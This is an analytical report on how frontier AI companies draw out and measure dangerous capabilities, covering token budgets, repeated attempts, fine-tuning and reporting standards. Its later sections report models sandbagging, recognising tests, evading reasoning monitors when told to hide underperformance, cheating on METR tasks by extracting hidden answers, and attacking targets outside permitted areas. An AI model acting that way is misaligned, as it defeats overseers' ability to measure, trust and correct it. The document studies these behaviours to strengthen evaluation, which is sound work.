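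Giving a model several attempts at a task is realistic if the user can tell which one worked, as a hacker can. Anthropic once counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten tries, but for a different reason: it expected that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. AI Lab Watch agreed with this reasoning and complained in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI were by then allowing only one attempt on tests of AI research.

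Google DeepMind made the opposite change. RE-Bench is a set of seven AI research tasks on which 0 stands for the solution a model is given at the start and 1 for a strong reference solution. According to AI Lab Watch, DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then recalculated it using several attempts and got about 0.72. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, gives a score of 0.73. Google still concluded that the model had not reached either of its tiers for machine learning research. That conclusion may well have been right, but a score of 0.15 would have suggested that the model was much further from those tiers.

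Counting only the best attempt can also overstate a model's capability. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) cautions that testers who select the best of several noisy scores on RE-Bench need to score the chosen solution again. Suppose eight solutions each have a true score of 0.50, and random scoring error has a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the eight measured scores will be about 0.64 on average. If the testers score that solution again, they should get about 0.50.

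The formula often overestimates how many tasks a model will solve with repeated attempts. It applies to one task with one success rate, but companies usually report an average over many tasks. If a model succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, its average is 10%. Using that average, the formula predicts that the model will solve about 65% of the tasks within ten attempts each. It will solve about 45%, because more attempts don't help on the half it can't do.

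Glazunov and Brand's crash tests are an extreme case. With Meta's prompt, a better crash detector and the shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo solved 26% of the problems in one attempt. If it had a 26% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved 95% of them within ten attempts. It solved 32%, and no more within twenty. The model could solve some of the problems reliably and almost none of the others.

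A model may also keep making the same mistake. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models from Anthropic and OpenAI submit up to 999 answers in a single run. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, they told the model after each answer whether it was correct, but 31.0% of runs still ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer. Another 0.3% ended because the model ran out of budget. Fresh runs avoid some of this repetition because the model doesn't see its earlier answers, but a gap in its knowledge will affect every run.

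Testers with a fixed budget also have to choose between one long attempt and many short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget for one long run into ten shorter runs, the share of questions solved on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with the ten short runs. Cutting an attempt short lowers its chance of success, *p*, and a larger number of attempts, *k*, may not make up for it.

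### Token and time budgets

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Testers usually limit the tokens, time or steps it may use on a task. A model that reaches the limit fails the task even if it was about to solve it.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the usual testing budgets with much larger ones. They gave six models the same simple scaffold and summarised the earlier part of a run whenever it became too long for the model's context window.

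| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

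The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual budgets were already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on those tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within a budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when the model gets weak feedback or none.

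Cyberattacks belong to the first kind. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only after the budget passed 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Models also need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. AISI roughly estimates thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and in cyber these probably include the attacks that companies worry about most.

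AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A company that capped its runs at 10 million tokens could have repeated the test a hundred times without success, then calculated a reassuringly low upper bound on the model's success rate.

The token cap used in a test can determine which tier a model appears to reach. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a company set its tier threshold at eight hours, the same model would fall below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

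Newer models tend to gain more from a large token budget, so a small one also understates progress from one model to the next. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A company that keeps its old budget for consistency may conclude that its new model is only slightly more capable than the last.

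A low token cap is useful in some tests because it keeps scores comparable between models, but those scores are poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. AISI wrote in May 2026 that its cap of 2.5 million tokens and its simple scaffold understated what models could do. Without the cap, however, the models solved so many of the tasks that AISI couldn't estimate a time horizon.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost only about $10 each on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Larger gains quickly become expensive, however, because each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. If a doubling adds four points, a gain of 20 points takes five doublings, or 32 times the budget.

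### Helpful-only versions and fine-tuning

A model that refuses a question about viruses gets no marks for it, even if it could have answered correctly. Counting refusals as correct, as OpenAI did for Astra, gives only an upper limit on the model's score, since it might have answered some of those questions wrongly. Testers who use a helpful-only version of the model can mark its actual answers.

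Under Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, companies should give their evaluation teams access, as appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Teams must also have enough engineering support to find and fix refusals and software bugs that lower the scores. A company has to prepare this extra version and guard it carefully, because it would be especially useful to a thief. Under the Code, companies should consider that security risk when deciding how much access to give.

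Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on examples of the kind of task in the test. It can teach the model to use an unfamiliar tool or stick to a required format, and so bring out knowledge it already has. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a company may learn little from benchmarking an early-stage model before fine-tuning it.

Good examples are hard to get when only a few experts can write them. Glazunov and Brand note that human researchers can work inside Naptime too, and that testers can then train a model on a record of the researchers' successful solutions. Fine-tuning can also add abilities the model didn't have. If a company trains a model on 500 worked attacks and the model then passes a hacking test, the company has learnt what the model can do after that training, which may be more than it could do when first released. The result still matters if outsiders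 will be able to train the model themselves because the company publishes the weights or somebody steals them.

### What weak testing does to a negative result

A low score can mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers failed to draw it out. How far a low score should reassure a company depends on three probabilities:

- *p* is the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability.
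- *m* is the chance that the test misses the capability if the model has it.
- *s* is the chance of a low score if the model doesn't have it.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the capability is present after a low score is:

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability (*p* = 0.3) and that 95% of the other 700, or 665 models, get a low score (*s* = 0.95). If testing is thorough and misses only 5% of the capable models (*m* = 0.05), 15 of them also score low, and the probability that a low-scoring model has the capability is 15 in 680, or about 2%. If testing is poor and misses half of the capable models (*m* = 0.5), 150 of them score low, and the probability is 150 in 815, or about 18%.

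The scores could be identical in the two cases, so a reader who doesn't know how thorough the testing was can't tell whether the remaining probability is 2% or 18%. For a capability that could lead to mass deaths, those probabilities might call for different safeguards.

Extra attempts help by reducing *m*. Suppose a model with the capability would succeed at the decisive task on 10% of attempts, its attempts are independent, and *s* stays at 0.95.

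| Attempts, all failed | Chance of missing the capability (*m*) | Probability that it is present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 29% |
| 10 | 35% | 14% |
| 30 | 4% | 2% |

A single failure barely changes the starting estimate of 30% that the model can do the task. Thirty failures are strong evidence that it can't, but only if it could have succeeded on each attempt. If the model needs 30 million tokens for a task and never gets more than 10 million, then *m*, the probability that a capable model fails an attempt, is 1, and repeating the test adds no evidence.

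The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. If other evidence had already raised *p* to 0.6, a low score would reduce it to about 7% with thorough testing and 44% with poor testing. Companies should expect *p* to rise as models improve. *m* may rise too if they keep the same testing budget, because newer models have more ability that appears only in long runs. A test that was good enough for last year's model may therefore be much less convincing for this year's.

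No company can measure *m* exactly, but it can learn something when a second team tests the same model. In 2025, AI Lab Watch drew attention to a subset of RE-Bench on which Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had previously measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The two teams' results for Sonnet 3.6 differed by 0.30, ten times the 0.03 difference between the two models in Anthropic's own tests.

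Anthropic cautioned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. AI Lab Watch assumed Anthropic's elicitation was weaker but acknowledged there might be a good reason. Both models are obsolete, and the two teams may have differed in more than effort. But a company in that position should assume it could be missing a good deal of its model's capability until it has explained the difference in scores.

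### How much elicitation is enough

Testers can always try another prompt or pay for a longer run, so a company needs a standard for when to stop. Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimizes the risk of under-elicitation. Testers must also limit the risk that a model deceives them, for instance by underperforming on purpose. The appendix mentions all the methods above except helpful-only versions and repeated attempts. Appendix 3.4 covers those two through its rules on access and on budgets for parallel runs.

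A company's testing must meet two minimum conditions. It has to match what the relevant misuse actors could get out of the model and how the company expects people to use it. For a scenario about novices and a known virus, the first condition might mean patient questioning with tools that anyone can buy. For a scenario about a state's hackers, it would mean custom scaffolds, long runs and perhaps fine-tuning. Under the second condition, a company that plans to sell its model as a coding agent must test it as one, not only as a chatbot. This condition also covers products that the company is merely considering and known uses of similar models that it can't rule out.

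The Code doesn't explain how a company should determine what misuse actors can do. A company that assumes attackers have little skill will need to do less testing, and outsiders will have trouble proving that assumption wrong. Cost is a weak excuse for a low testing standard in cyber, because an attacker can afford $10 a run as easily as a company can.

Some evaluators would rather look for the upper limit of a model's capability. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing over a range of budgets, partly because the top of the range indicates what well-resourced actors could achieve. Attackers will also have years to experiment after release, whereas the company may have tested for only a few weeks. As the price of computing falls, a criminal gang may soon be able to afford a method that only a government can afford today. Anyone who steals the weights can ignore the company's limits on use.

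One objection is that heavy elicitation overstates realistic risk, and McFadyen and colleagues' own results partly support it. They counted a task as solved if any answer in the run was correct, even if the model later changed its mind. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 9 points when it wasn't. A hacker gets such feedback from the target, but someone trying to grow a virus may wait weeks for a culture that fails and still not know which step went wrong.

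Test tasks can also leave out the hardest part of an attack. Glazunov and Brand point out that each of their challenges contained a flaw and a known way to reach it, while much of a security researcher's work is finding where to look. A company that treated GPT-4 Turbo's 100% score as a measure of its ability to carry out real attacks could have imposed heavy safeguards on a model that was little help to real attackers, and defenders would have lost a useful tool.

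This objection is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but it doesn't make a low score from weak testing more convincing. A company that wants to rule a capability out should test close to the upper limit, because if the model fails with every advantage, it will probably fail with fewer. If the model succeeds, the company can remove the advantages one at a time and see how much it still helps a novice without expert feedback or a criminal with a small budget. The company would need to decide in advance which result counts for the tier, because otherwise it could keep removing advantages until the score looked safe.

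Not every model needs this much work. The Code's recitals allow a less advanced method where it can conclusively rule out the risk, and the Frontier Model Forum says companies adjust their tests to their resources, the capability they expect and the planned use. A small model that does far worse than one already known to be safe doesn't need weeks of fine-tuning. Lighter testing makes less sense for a company's most capable model, especially if its last one was already close to the risk tier.

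For a model near a risk tier, one sign of sufficient testing is that extra effort no longer raises the score. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that measure, all ten models in their cyber tests were still improving at 50 million tokens. A score that has levelled off is only partly reassuring, because it may rise again with a better scaffold.

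Irregular proposes a cheaper guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets, where the model rarely finishes, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that fail anyway. Testers can look for the lowest point. If 100 runs at $5 each produce two successes, each success costs $250. If 100 runs at $10 each produce ten, each success costs $100, so the larger budget is better value. This method suits a scenario about criminals who want a profit. A government determined to break into one particular system would pay far more than the lowest cost per success, so a company worried about that scenario should keep testing at budgets well past the lowest point.

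## Models that underperform on purpose, recognise tests or cheat

Longer runs and better tools only help if the model does the task the testers set. A model might underperform on purpose, behave differently because it has recognised a test, or get marks without doing the work. More testing effort doesn't reliably fix these problems, and a longer run may give the model more chances to find a flaw in the scoring.

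| Behaviour | Effect on a capability score | Effect on a test of how the model behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | Too low | Little direct effect |
| Recognising a test | Too low if the model then holds back | Usually too favourable, but too harsh if the model is careless because it thinks nothing is real |
| Cheating | Too high if it counts as success; possibly too low if it counts as failure | Unfavourable if testers notice it, too favourable if they don't |

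A company that wants to show its model is below a tier should worry most about scores that are too low.

### Whether training can recover a hidden ability

Researchers can't easily tell whether an ordinary model is sandbagging, because they don't know what it can do, so they build models with a hidden ability that they can measure. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes the usual method. The researchers trained a model to copy a weak model's answers unless the prompt contained a password, in which case it copied a strong model's answers. They could then use the password to measure the model's full ability, and check how much of it a tester could recover without the password.

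*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) recounts encouraging early results in which reinforcement learning largely recovered these models' hidden ability. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. But training can only strengthen attempts that the model makes, so if the model never produces a good answer, there is nothing to reward.

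Jang and colleagues built models to exploit this weakness. One, based on the small open model Qwen3-14B, normally passed about 65% of the test cases in a set of coding tasks, but only about 20% when the task contained a sign that it was part of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning doubled or tripled the score of a weakly trained version but barely improved a strongly trained one. On a biology test with a search tool, another model got worse at questions marked as an evaluation while it improved at the rest.

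Fine-tuning on correct worked examples recovered the ability because the examples came from outside the model. The coding models needed at most about 100 training steps on examples from a smaller model. On the biology test, ten steps raised the score from 80% to 98%, matching the score of a model that had never learned to underperform.

A company can therefore do a lot to counter sandbagging if it has good examples of the task. It may not have them for weapons-related work, and writing them could be dangerous. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that full examples may be unavailable in the cases that matter most. An outside tester would also need permission to train the model.

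These models underperformed because researchers had trained them to. Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about deliberately underperforming when they have enough information about their training. They did so more often when they discovered the information in their surroundings than when the researchers supplied it in the system prompt. However, the researchers did not show any frontier model carrying out this strategy through a whole training run.

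### Searching for underperformance without knowing it is there

A company that tests its own new model doesn't know whether the model has hidden abilities to recover. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that researchers from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran to study this problem. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test by ten percentage points or more unless they received a password. The other three did not underperform in this way, though some had odd but harmless behaviours. A second team had to identify which models were underperforming. It had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then 80 more in which it could train them.

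| Stage | Underperforming models caught | Honest models wrongly flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| With training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

After the first stage, the searchers wrote that they were confident only one of the five models should be deployed, but that model was underperforming. They caught it in the second stage but became less suspicious of the other underperforming model, which they had correctly flagged before. They had run out of time to train that model on the hacking challenges where it held back, and later analysis suggested that this training would have exposed it.

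Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the test task recovered the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a rise after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The reason for the rise may not matter much to a company that wants to know what its model can do, because the higher score is the better estimate either way. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution. However, the examples have to come from the test itself. Training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, did not work.

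Five models and one team of searchers are too few to give reliable error rates. The contest may also have been harder than real life, because a model that decides to underperform might write its plan down, which these models had no need to do. It may have been easier in another respect, because such a model might resist training better than a password-locked one.

A detector's success on one hidden ability is a poor guide to its success on another. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on small models and found that a detector could work on a fixed case but fail on a revised one. They also tried probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Some probes flagged about 99% of the examples from models that the researchers had fine-tuned harmlessly, because the probes had learned to recognise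 fine-tuning rather than sandbagging.

### What companies measure when a model recognises a test

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it are separate things. Companies mostly count mentions, because they can search a model's written reasoning for them. A low count may mean that the model rarely recognises tests, or that it recognises them but rarely mentions it.

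In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that test recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, published a year later, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in simulated workspaces to predict how Astra would behave. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%.

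Apollo found much higher rates of test recognition in its own tests of Astra for deception and sabotage. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. Because of these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment.

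The gap between 9.6% and 50.6% shows that a test recognition rate means little without a description of the test. The rate also doesn't show whether recognition affected the result. In one useful check of this, OpenAI compared how often two models were flagged for serious misbehaviour in the replayed tasks. Astra received 34 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, so Astra had 53% fewer. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra had about 57% fewer. Astra's better result therefore did not depend on the tasks in which it said it recognised a test, but it could still have depended on tasks in which it recognised one without saying so.

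OpenAI also counts cases of what it calls oversight gaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Another model identifies these cases from the written reasoning. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't establish what caused the behaviour.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking open-source projects outside the challenge, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled the internet out more explicitly. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the 60 runs exaggerate the danger. But AISI notes that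 other developers' models have wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before going out of bounds, so attacking only when it believes the environment is simulated would offer little protection. AISI was still studying how much this belief influenced Astra.

All these Astra figures come from tests of behaviour. A company that uses a low capability score to rule out a risk tier should measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested during the capability test, and compare scores between runs where it does and runs where it doesn't.

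### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

These checks rely on a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI disclosed when it released Astra that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning and actions can detect misbehaviour. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

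OpenAI then tested sandbagging directly by telling both models to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the answers Astra got wrong on purpose, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice flagged almost none from either model. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

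This is evidence of what Astra can do when asked, and OpenAI reports no case in which it sandbagged unprompted. When OpenAI only mentioned that it was monitoring the reasoning, Astra did not try to hide its underperformance on these questions. It also seemed unable to conceal the long reasoning that hard problems require. OpenAI is also reassured by Astra's better record of respecting restrictions, but some of that record comes from tests that Astra may have recognised.

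AISI found that Astra, without any written reasoning, could solve competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, though leaked test questions may have inflated this figure. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. A monitor has less to read when a model can do more without writing down its reasoning. AISI also found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber runs, so an outside tester who had only the summaries could not have checked those runs properly.

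### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a person, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can run. METR used more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

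The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task doesn't allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR's estimate depended on how it treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
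|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks are reliable. Discarding the runs that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

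An invented example shows why the scoring rule can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person a day. It solves four without cheating, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 67% (4 of 6) if the testers discard the attempts that involved cheating. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore shorter than a day under the first rule and longer than a day under the other two. If the tests include few tasks longer than a day, the testers have to extrapolate to estimate how much longer.

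Each rule also assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have failed every time, so the score is probably too low. It could still be too high if the testers missed some cheating and counted it as honest success. Counting cheating as success assumes the model could have solved all of those tasks. Discarding the attempts assumes the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats more when it is stuck, the remaining tasks will be too easy and the score too high.

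Suppose a company had set a tier at 24 hours. Reporting only the 11.3 hours would suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol was well below the tier, while reporting only the 71 hours would place it well above. The two intervals overlap between 13 and 40 hours, so the data don't show whether the model is above or below the tier. A reader would see this only if the report gave the scoring rule, the results under the other rules and the intervals.

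METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. It judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies partly on an expectation that the model would follow the trend and on test results from the developer.

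A lower cheating rate in a later model would not necessarily be good news. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. The same question arises in OpenAI's report on Astra. In one set of very hard hacking tasks with a decoy target outside the permitted area, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra reasoned mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about the decoy. This makes it less likely that Astra held back because it had spotted the trap, but Astra's reasoning is also less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

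METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A report should therefore describe what the testers told the model about forbidden methods and how they scored attempts that used them. OpenAI does some of this for Astra. In one benchmark, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, an attempt counts only if a judging model confirms that Astra used the intended flaw. In a test of Astra's ability to train other models, cheating scores zero.

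### What a report should state

A company that never looked for sandbagging can truthfully report that it found no evidence of it, so a report should name each check, the tests it covered and the model version on which the company ran it. If the check involved fine-tuning, the report should say whether the training used correct examples or only rewards, because the two gave opposite results in Jang and colleagues' experiments.

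Readers also need to know how often a check misses a sandbagging model and how often it flags an honest one. As with weak elicitation, a clean result means little if the check would miss most sandbagging models. The report should state whether an error rate applies to single answers or whole models. OpenAI's 11% applies to single questions, so a monitor could miss sandbagging on most questions and still detect it at some point in a long test. The report should also state which models the company used to measure the error rates, since a rate from a small password-locked model may not hold for a frontier one.

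The report should state how many transcripts the company reviewed, how it chose them, whether a person or another model read them, and whether reviewers saw the full reasoning, a summary or only the actions. A small random sample can easily contain no cheating even if the model sometimes cheats. Careful reading can expose problems that the score doesn't show. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. OpenAI analysed the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that only one would. OpenAI retired the test because of this and other limitations.

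Finally, the company should work out whether its conclusion would still hold if the checks had failed. For cheating, it can name, before the test, the scoring rule that will decide the tier, and then publish the score under each rule. For sandbagging, it can estimate how far the model would have had to hold back to change the tier. OpenAI placed Astra below High in AI self-improvement based partly on a score of 78% on a test of debugging research experiments, which was below the company's threshold. If Astra had held back by 16 points on that test, as it did on the knowledge test when told to underperform, its full score would have been about 94%. Nothing suggests that it did, but OpenAI could report whether 94% would have put the model in the High tier.

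## What a report should disclose about elicitation

Readers can judge how well a company tested its model only if the company describes the testing. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is one of the most detailed guides to what to include. It covers benchmark tests of biological and chemical abilities, but most of its elicitation rules would suit a hacking test just as well.

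### How STREAM works

STREAM's eight designers include staff of METR, GovAI, Stanford University and SecureBio, which develops some of the tests that companies use. The three lead designers each drafted a standard from an earlier checklist. They combined their drafts and asked 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies for comments. Five people then used a near-final version to score two published reports, and the designers clarified the wording in response.

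The standard has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the company has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns and what a high or low score would mean |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, what type they were, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, its safeguards and the methods for drawing out its ability |
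| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people or other models did on the test |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it and who disagreed |

Some criteria are alternatives. For example, one group applies if people marked the answers and another if a model did.

A company gets half a point for giving the minimum information under a criterion and a full point for also giving all or most of the rest. For example, it gets half a point if it publishes a margin of error for its test score, and a full point if it also states how many times it ran the test and labels the figures clearly. The designers think outsiders can properly scrutinise a report only if it satisfies every criterion, so the half points mainly reward honest but incomplete efforts.

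A company could run a weak test and still earn every point by describing it fully, but readers would then be able to see that the test was weak. The details have to be in the model report itself, so a company gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the test.

### The model version and its safeguards

At a minimum, a company must state whether it tested the same version of the model that it released. To get full credit, a company that tested only an earlier version must also estimate how much the two versions differ in ability. Earlier versions are often less capable, so a low score in November may be poor evidence about a model that the company trained for another month and released in January.

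The company must also list the safeguards that were active during each test and state whether the testers tried to get around them. Full credit requires a measure of their effort. In one of the standard's invented examples, a team spends 240 person-hours developing its methods, including 47 jailbreaking techniques. If refusals affected the result, the company should also disclose how many there were, so that readers can work out how much of a low score might be due to them.

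The version of a model without safeguards doesn't always score highest. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests. They suggest that training a model not to refuse can damage its other abilities. A company should test both versions, publish both scores and treat the higher one as the better estimate of what the model can do.

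### How the testers ran the model

To earn half a point, the company must list its elicitation methods, including how it prompted the model, how it chose among several answers, and any tools, scaffold or fine-tuning it used. To earn a full point, it must describe them in detail by explaining how the testers developed their prompts, what data they used for fine-tuning, the limits on time or tokens, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

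Readers learn very little from a phrase such as "we used custom fine-tuning", because the testers may have used ten examples or ten thousand. In STREAM's own example, the model can use up to 16,384 tokens per answer, twice the limit in the company's product, and six researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation. With these details, a reader can tell that the token limit would be far too low for a long hacking task, since AISI has found that some of those need tens of millions of tokens.

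STREAM also requires a prediction of how much the model's performance might improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if the company will publish the weights. Readers can use this prediction to estimate how long a finding that the model is below a tier will remain valid. The longer period matters for a model with public weights because the company can't withdraw the model if someone finds a better scaffold.

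### Runs, uncertainty and other conditions

A model's best run can score well above its average. In one STREAM example, the average is 47.3% and the best run reaches 68.8%. That run used a slightly different, more academic prompt, so the gap might be due to the prompt as well as luck. Testers could check by running that prompt several more times.

The same example gives a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, based on ten runs of the test. The runs had a standard deviation of 8.2 points, which gives a standard error of about 2.6 points (8.2 / √10). The interval extends about twice that far on either side of its midpoint, so it seems to reflect only run-to-run variation in the score.

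That interval leaves out the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's industry department, gives an interval that reflects this uncertainty, 74% to 89% for a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly.

Suppose the model that averaged 47.3% took a test with 48 questions. Uncertainty from the choice of questions could be as much as 14 points either way, compared with five points from variation between runs. Running the test another hundred times would hardly reduce the 14 points, because the questions would be the same. A report should state which kind of uncertainty its interval covers. A company that gives only the narrower interval may seem to have ruled out a capability when it hasn't.

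STREAM's last item on performance covers results under other test conditions, such as different safeguards or tools. In its example, an extra scaffold raises the average from 47.3% to 52.6%. Also raising the resource limit and taking the best of five answers brings it to 63.7%. These results show that the standard setup left a good deal of ability unused, but not how much of the last 11 points came from the extra resources and how much from taking the best of five answers.

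This is one of the weaker items in the standard, because a company that tried no other conditions can still get full credit by explaining why. A good explanation might be that the model already scored close to the maximum. If a company writes only that it lacked time, readers should treat the model's score as a lower bound.

### How three reports from 2025 compared

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. For most tests, two analysts graded the report separately and wrote down their reasons. All three researchers then discussed the grades and settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of the Gemini report because time was short.

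For 16 of the 23 criteria the researchers counted, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully, and for eight of those, at least one report met it fully. Individual reports did much worse. OpenAI partly or fully met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

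All three companies used versions of the same virology test, so they could have fixed some of these gaps by copying one another. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out human scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic included. Other details, such as the number of questions, were often available in the paper that introduced the test.

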